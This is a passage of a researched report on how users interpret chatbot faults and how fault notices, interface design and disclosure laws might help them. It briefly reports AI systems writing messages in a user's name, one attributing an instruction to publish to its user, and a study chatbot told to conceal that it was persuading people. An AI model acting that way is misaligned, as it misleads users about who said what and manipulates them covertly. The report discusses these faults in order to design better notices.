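In November 2024, 470 American adults without expertise in AI watched one of the videos or none, then rated from 1 to 7 how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities. People who had seen the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned. It appeared for cognitive capacities, such as remembering things, and for a group the researchers call emotional, which includes having intentions and which companion-video viewers rated 2.15 on average, compared with 1.62 for everyone else.

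The companion message made people somewhat more willing to attribute intentions to language models, though their ratings stayed near the bottom of the scale. The machine and tool videos did not lower ratings below those of people who saw no video. Ratings of emotional capacities had little room to fall, but cognitive ratings had plenty, and explaining the mechanism did not lower those either.

The machine video did make people's agreement with an AI depend more on whether its answers were consistent. In August 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new people, again finding higher ratings after the companion video, and added eight factual questions. Participants could consult answers from a fictitious system called Theta, half of which contradicted themselves. One answer was that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, followed by a statement that diving there is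 completely banned. Across all groups, participants agreed with Theta on 85% of questions where its answer was consistent and 62% where it was not. Among people who had seen the machine video, the drop was larger, from 87% to 57%.

Readers can see a self-contradiction for themselves, so this result is the closest in the study to showing how people respond to a malfunction. People who had just learned how a model produces text seem to have been more willing to discard a faulty answer. The researchers did not ask them why they thought Theta had contradicted itself, so we don't know whether the video also changed their explanations.

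### Names, emoji and small talk

Companies can also change the chatbot instead of the message about it. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 3,500 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o in their own languages about everyday subjects such as food. Of these, 1,100 used the same version. The other 2,400, in six of the countries, each used one of four versions that differed in how humanlike they were.

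The researchers varied a chatbot's design and its sociability. The more humanlike design had a human emoji and a name such as Alex, used informal language, and varied the speed and length of its replies. The other design had a robot emoji and answered quickly in a neutral tone. The sociability features included warmth, follow-up questions and adapting to the user's style. On a five-point scale, people rated the chatbot with both the humanlike design and the sociability features 0.39 points more humanlike than the one with neither. Each alone added about 0.2 points, so the two effects seem to add up.

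Yet the humanlike versions did not significantly change how conscious, intelligent or competent people thought the chatbot was. People wrote more, but they did not entrust more points to the chatbot in a game with real rewards. The effects also seemed to differ by country, and Japanese participants reported less trust in one of the more humanlike versions. The researchers treat these differences as exploratory because only about 100 people in each country used each version.

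The first 1,100 people gave very different answers depending on the question. When asked to rate whether the chatbot was conscious, 75% placed it on the conscious side of the scale. When asked what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. They more often mentioned the flow of the conversation (32%), how well the chatbot understood their perspective (24%) and how fast it replied (23%).

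If these cues make a chatbot seem human, some faults should weaken that impression and others should preserve it. A loop interrupts the conversation, much as the robot iCub interrupted the melody by moving endlessly between two keys. The tenant's invented message keeps the conversation flowing, and the chatbot even seems to understand her situation. This is an inference, because neither research team staged a loop or an invented message. At most, their results suggest what a user will already believe about a chatbot when it fails.

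### Why a company might keep the human touches

A humanlike manner can be useful to a company whose chatbot makes mistakes. *Artificial Normality* (Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that because people expect humans to make mistakes, a minor error seems more normal when the chatbot seems more human, so users put less effort into finding out what caused it. Two experiments generally supported this account, and users who saw the chatbot as more human stayed more satisfied after an error.

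Brendel and colleagues report that people do less *error attribution* when a chatbot is humanlike, meaning that they search less for the cause of an error. This search comes before anyone decides whom to blame, so the finding is narrower than "people blame humanlike chatbots less". A customer who shrugs at a wrong delivery date hasn't forgiven the chatbot or cleared the company, because she hasn't asked what caused the mistake.

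This fits Joo's finding that people who see more of a human mind in an AI blame it more for moral misdeeds, and sometimes blame the company less. A humanlike manner may stop customers from asking what went wrong after a small error. They will ask anyway after a serious failure, but may then put some of the blame on the chatbot because it seems human, and both reactions benefit the company. Brendel and colleagues advise designers that humanlike features matter most for chatbots that are likely to make errors, such as those built on language models.

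The theory concerns minor errors that people also make. People don't write "I am a disgrace" 86 times by accident, so a human manner is unlikely to make Gemini's loop seem normal. It might make the loop more alarming, since a person who did this would be in serious distress. A company that gives its chatbot a name and a warm tone so that users will excuse wrong dates may therefore be making the chatbot's strangest faults look worse, though testing this would require an experiment with both minor and strange errors.

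### Showing what the machine received

When a fault occurs, the interface can show users part of the process that produced it. The robot Pepper has a tablet on its chest that displays the words its speech recognition has picked up. For *Should robots display what they hear?*, Rudaz and Licoppe (2025) recorded people talking to Pepper at a science museum in Paris. Eye-tracking showed that people looked more at the tablet and less at the robot's head and gestures as a conversation went on.

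The researchers then examined two video fragments. In both, Pepper misrecognised what someone said but gave a response that happened to fit, so the person carried on as if nothing was wrong. After reading the transcript, the person treated the same response as an error. Even a shared action such as a handshake could become a failure. Rudaz and Licoppe therefore warn designers that a transcript can create trouble in a conversation that was going well.

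Two fragments can show that this happens but not how often. The warning also applies less to the faults in this report, because users have already noticed them. The tenant knows that something odd has happened because her own next message is on the screen, but she doesn't know that the program wrote it.

An interface could give her that information by marking who wrote each line. The markers in the model's token string are not reliable enough, because the model can generate a user marker itself. But the product has a separate record of what she typed, so it could put a coloured bar beside only those words. The invented thank-you would appear without a bar. The same display would have helped Gareth Dwyer when Claude Code's output attributed the instruction to publish to him. He would still not have known why the instruction appeared, but he would not have had to argue with the tool about who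 wrote it.

OpenAI's classifier cuts off an imitated voice without explaining what happened. A user who hears "No!" followed by a copy of their own voice and then silence may well conclude that someone stopped the chatbot from saying more. A short recorded message, played immediately in a clearly different voice, could tell them that the system had produced the wrong voice and that the software had stopped it. This proposal is also untested.

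### Apologies and next steps

Many products display an apology when they fail. Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors*, tested whether politeness makes people more forgiving. They had 59 engineering students work with either a robot arm that fetched coloured cubes or a small robotic vehicle that drove between coloured rooms. Each student tried a polite and a strict version of the robot, both with and without errors. Students rated the error-free strict robot more favourably than the polite robot that made errors.

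Politeness here meant greeting the student and offering choices, and the robot did not apologise after an error. The versions also made different errors: the strict arm brought cubes in an unhelpful order, while the polite one asked the student to choose a colour and then brought a cube of a different colour. Having a choice ignored is probably more annoying than an awkward order, and it could also look more deliberate. The students rated their enjoyment, satisfaction and trust, so we can't tell from the results how they explained the errors.

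Studies of actual apologies have had mixed results. Kumar and colleagues cite one in which people responded better when a robot acknowledged its mistake in a friendly way, and another in which people preferred a robot that ignored its errors to one that politely acknowledged or explained them.

Who apologises may affect how a user explains a fault. "I'm sorry, I was careless" presents the chatbot as someone who could have taken more care. "We're sorry, our software failed to stop the reply" attributes the regret to people, who can feel it, and places the cause in the software. The second wording at least doesn't suggest a motive to the user, though none of these studies compared the two.

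*Working with troubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots* (Förster, Romeo and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment presented by the speech researcher Gabriel Skantze. One person guided another around a virtual campus while error-prone speech recognition garbled much of what they said. The participants very seldom responded with anything like "sorry, I did not understand". Instead, they asked questions that moved the task forward, as someone might ask whether there is a red building ahead. A chatbot's failure message could likewise begin with what the user can do next.

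### What the disclosure laws require

Some governments now require chatbots to carry notices, though not about faults. In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm Cobalt explains that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July, postponed other deadlines but not this one. The one exception is a separate duty to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with that duty.

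Article 50(1) requires providers to design chatbots so that people learn they are interacting with an AI, at the latest when the interaction begins. It makes exceptions where this is obvious and for some law enforcement systems. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain its reading of the rule. The notice must tell people about the "artificial, non-human nature" of what they are talking to. One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects periodic reminders to be necessary in riskier settings, such as AI companions, legal advice and conversations with people in distress.

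The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies only to companion chatbots. The governor approved it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers systems that can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations, and exempts chatbots with certain narrower uses, as Lisson, Feinstein and Floyd explain in *SB 243*. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Regulations Approved by California Gov. Newsom* (2025) reports that companies must notify users that the software isn't human and give additional notices to users they know are minors. They must also publish a protocol for keeping suicidal content from users. In September 2026 the governor signed further child-protection laws, including limits on chatbot sessions, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive'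 social media*.

New York had already passed its own companion chatbot law, S-3008C. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* lists it with California's among the first of their kind. Its main requirement, as Higley (2026) describes it in *How to signal chatbots aren't human — without emotional harm*, is that companion platforms give a reminder, at intervals of three hours or less, that the companion is not a person and "is unable to feel human emotion".

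### Why "this is an AI" explains so little

The tenant was trying to decide whether her chatbot wanted to turn her against her landlord or had failed to stop writing. She never thought it was a person. A notice that reads "You are interacting with an AI" is equally true in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and, by Bayes' rule, it should not change her suspicion.

New York's wording goes further by ruling out human emotion. But a chatbot could in principle have a plan without emotions, so the reminder doesn't rule out the tenant's theory. Someone reading Gemini's despairing messages would learn from it that human emotion isn't the cause, but not what the cause is. The wording is also more definite than the research on Gemma and Claude, which left open whether these models have something like feelings. A user who suspects that the company is silencing the chatbot's hidden self could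 easily take the reminder as more silencing.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared a notice that only identifies an AI with one that gives users new information. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no notice. Another saw a card labelled "AI-generated" before the chat and a banner throughout it. The third group saw the same label, with a card that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide that it was trying to persuade them.

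| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label had practically no effect, although 98% of those who saw it could recall it afterwards. People already knew that they were talking to an AI, and 98% or 99% of every group said so, including the group without a label. Almost 30% of the people who saw no label mistakenly remembered seeing one.

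A card showing participants the chatbot's instructions, which they hadn't known, halved the chatbot's influence on them. Participants who read the card also found the conversation more manipulative and argued back more, but they were not significantly angrier. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which part of the card made the difference, because they tested disclosure of the chatbot's position, method and concealment together. They also warn that the effect may weaken as people get used to such notices, and that a company could write a misleading one.

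The experiment concerned persuasion by a chatbot that worked as its operators intended, so the campaign had a motive to disclose. A mechanical failure has no such motive behind it, so the equivalent disclosure would explain what caused the fault. It seems reasonable to expect users to find this more useful than another label, but the experiment doesn't show this.

Labels that identify an AI are still useful. If an AI agent emails the tenant's landlord on her behalf, he may not know that a machine wrote the message. The Commission's guidelines cover this case and advise that the agent also disclose whom it is acting for. The label keeps him from mistaking the agent for a person, but if the email demands a rent strike that the tenant never asked for, he will need a different notice to understand the failure.

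### Repeated reminders

Lawmakers hope that regularly reminding people that a chatbot is not human will keep them from becoming too attached to it. Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* objects that most users already know this, so reminders are not the most effective way to prevent harm. In an opinion paper of February 2026, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, the communication researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo and the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius argue that reminders may themselves do harm.

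In her interview with Higley, Campos-Castillo says several studies have found that people who feel close to a chatbot know it isn't human and become attached anyway. She argues that many people confide in chatbots because they believe a machine won't judge or tease them. Reminding them that it's a machine might therefore encourage them to share more intimate details, which tends to strengthen attachment. Reminders could also distress people who feel they have nobody else, and she fears that some might harm themselves trying to join the chatbot in its own reality.

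These concerns are serious but come from research on related questions, not from a trial that gave reminders to some people and not others. The two researchers call for such work, particularly on wording and timing, and accept that reminders may be useful in some situations. The banner in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment was a kind of constant reminder, and it changed neither how warmly people felt towards the chatbot nor how manipulative they found it. But those conversations lasted only two to six turns and concerned public policy, so they are weak evidence about someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

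Users may also interpret a reminder about drift through the character that has drifted, as Dawkins's joke about the "mothership" suggests. The Commission worries about "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing a message they see too often. Both problems are reasons to show a notice only when something has happened and to make it specific to that event.

### Three notices for one loop

Suppose the tenant asks the chatbot to shorten her letter and it fills the screen with "I have let you down again," repeated over and over. The software stops the reply after the twentieth copy. The company then has to decide what to tell her. The table gives three possible notices, all invented for this example.

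| Notice | Wording | What it lets the tenant predict |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | "Something went wrong. Please try again." | Almost nothing, except that another attempt might work |
| Technical | "Generation halted: repetition limit exceeded (7-token sequence, 20 copies, top-p 0.9)." | A good deal if she knows how sampling works, and otherwise very little |
| Plain | "The chatbot was repeating one sentence, so our software stopped it. Each copy made another more likely, whatever the sentence was about. We don't know why it wrote the sentence the first time. Start a new chat and paste in your letter. If you continue here, the repetition may return." | The loop may return in this chat, a new chat is a better bet, and a sentence about soup could get stuck in the same way |

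The vague notice may give her bad advice. If she tries again in the same conversation and the 20 copies are still in the transcript, they make the model more likely to write a twenty-first. If it does, the chatbot will seem to her to have returned to its guilt after an interruption, even more like a person who can't let something go. The notice also fits any theory she might have, since "something went wrong" could describe a software fault or an emotional breakdown.

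The technical notice is accurate and an engineer could act on it, but a tenant who has never heard of a token learns only that the company has a name for what happened. The notice might reassure her that the fault is mechanical, but it gives her no way to check whether that is true. The Commission similarly considers technical wording such as "this system uses LLMs" insufficient on its own in AI labels.

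She can test the claims in the plain notice. If the new chat shortens her letter normally, the notice was right about the next step. She also learns from the notice, when she needs to know it, that any sentence can get repeated in a loop, which made such a difference in the earlier worked example. If she later sees a harmless sentence loop, that will match what she read.

Unlike Google's label "infinite looping bug", the plain notice makes clear that the company can't explain the first copy. The company also shouldn't add "The chatbot has no feelings", because the loop can't show that and the sentence wouldn't help her predict anything about her letter.

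The notice should draw on the software's records or on engineers, since a chatbot's own account of its faults is unreliable. The company also has to check that the advice is true for its product. If the software deletes the repeated text before the conversation continues, for example, the warning about carrying on is unnecessary. Anthropic's incident reports gave users causes and dates, but they came out days or weeks after the faults. A notice in the chat can't be as thorough, and it can cover only faults that software can recognise at once.

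Loops are among the easiest failures to recognise, because a program only has to count repeated lines. It will sometimes mistake requested repetition for a loop, as when a teacher asks for the same line 20 times to print on a worksheet. A "Continue anyway" button would let the user override the mistake and be less irritating than a setting that suppresses all repetition.

Role bleed is harder to detect, because it often happens when the software misses the signal to stop. A second check could look for a user marker inside the chatbot's reply and then show a notice such as "The program wrote the message below in your name. You did not send it." Persona drift has no clear threshold, so a notice about it should claim less, such as "This chat has become long, which can change how the chatbot writes. Open a new chat to compare." Users could then see whether the strange manner depends on the conversation.

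### Tested and untested advice

Most of this advice combines a result from one setting with what engineers know about the faults. The table separates the two.

| Recommendation | What researchers have tested | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Don't present the chatbot as a companion | A companion video raised the mental capacities people ascribed to language models | Users would explain fewer faults by motives |
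| Explain how it produces text | A machine video made people less likely to accept contradictory answers | It would also change how they explain loops and role bleed |
| Mark the words that the user typed | Reading a robot's transcript changed how people judged its response in two recordings | Users would recognise invented messages as the program's |
| Stop loops and suggest a new chat | Repeated text in the input makes further copies more likely | A prompt to restart would change the user's explanation as well as end the loop |
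| Name the cause and the next step | Disclosing a chatbot's instructions halved its persuasive effect | Disclosing the cause of a fault would be similarly useful |
| Let the company apologise, not the chatbot | Apologies by robots have had mixed results | A chatbot's apology encourages users to look for a motive |

An experiment could test several of these inferences together. Researchers could stage the tenant's loop for a few hundred people and show each one of the three notices or none. To avoid suggesting a motive, they would first ask participants to write in their own words what had happened, and would sort the answers with Malle's coding scheme. Participants would then choose between replying to the chatbot and opening a new chat, and finally predict what the chatbot would do if the next task were a soup recipe.

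The researchers should also ask people how satisfied they were. According to Brendel and colleagues, a notice that draws attention to an error makes it seem less normal, which may make users like the product less. If so, the plain notice could help people explain the error most accurately but leave them with the lowest opinion of the chatbot, and a company that tested its notices only on customer satisfaction would choose the vague one.
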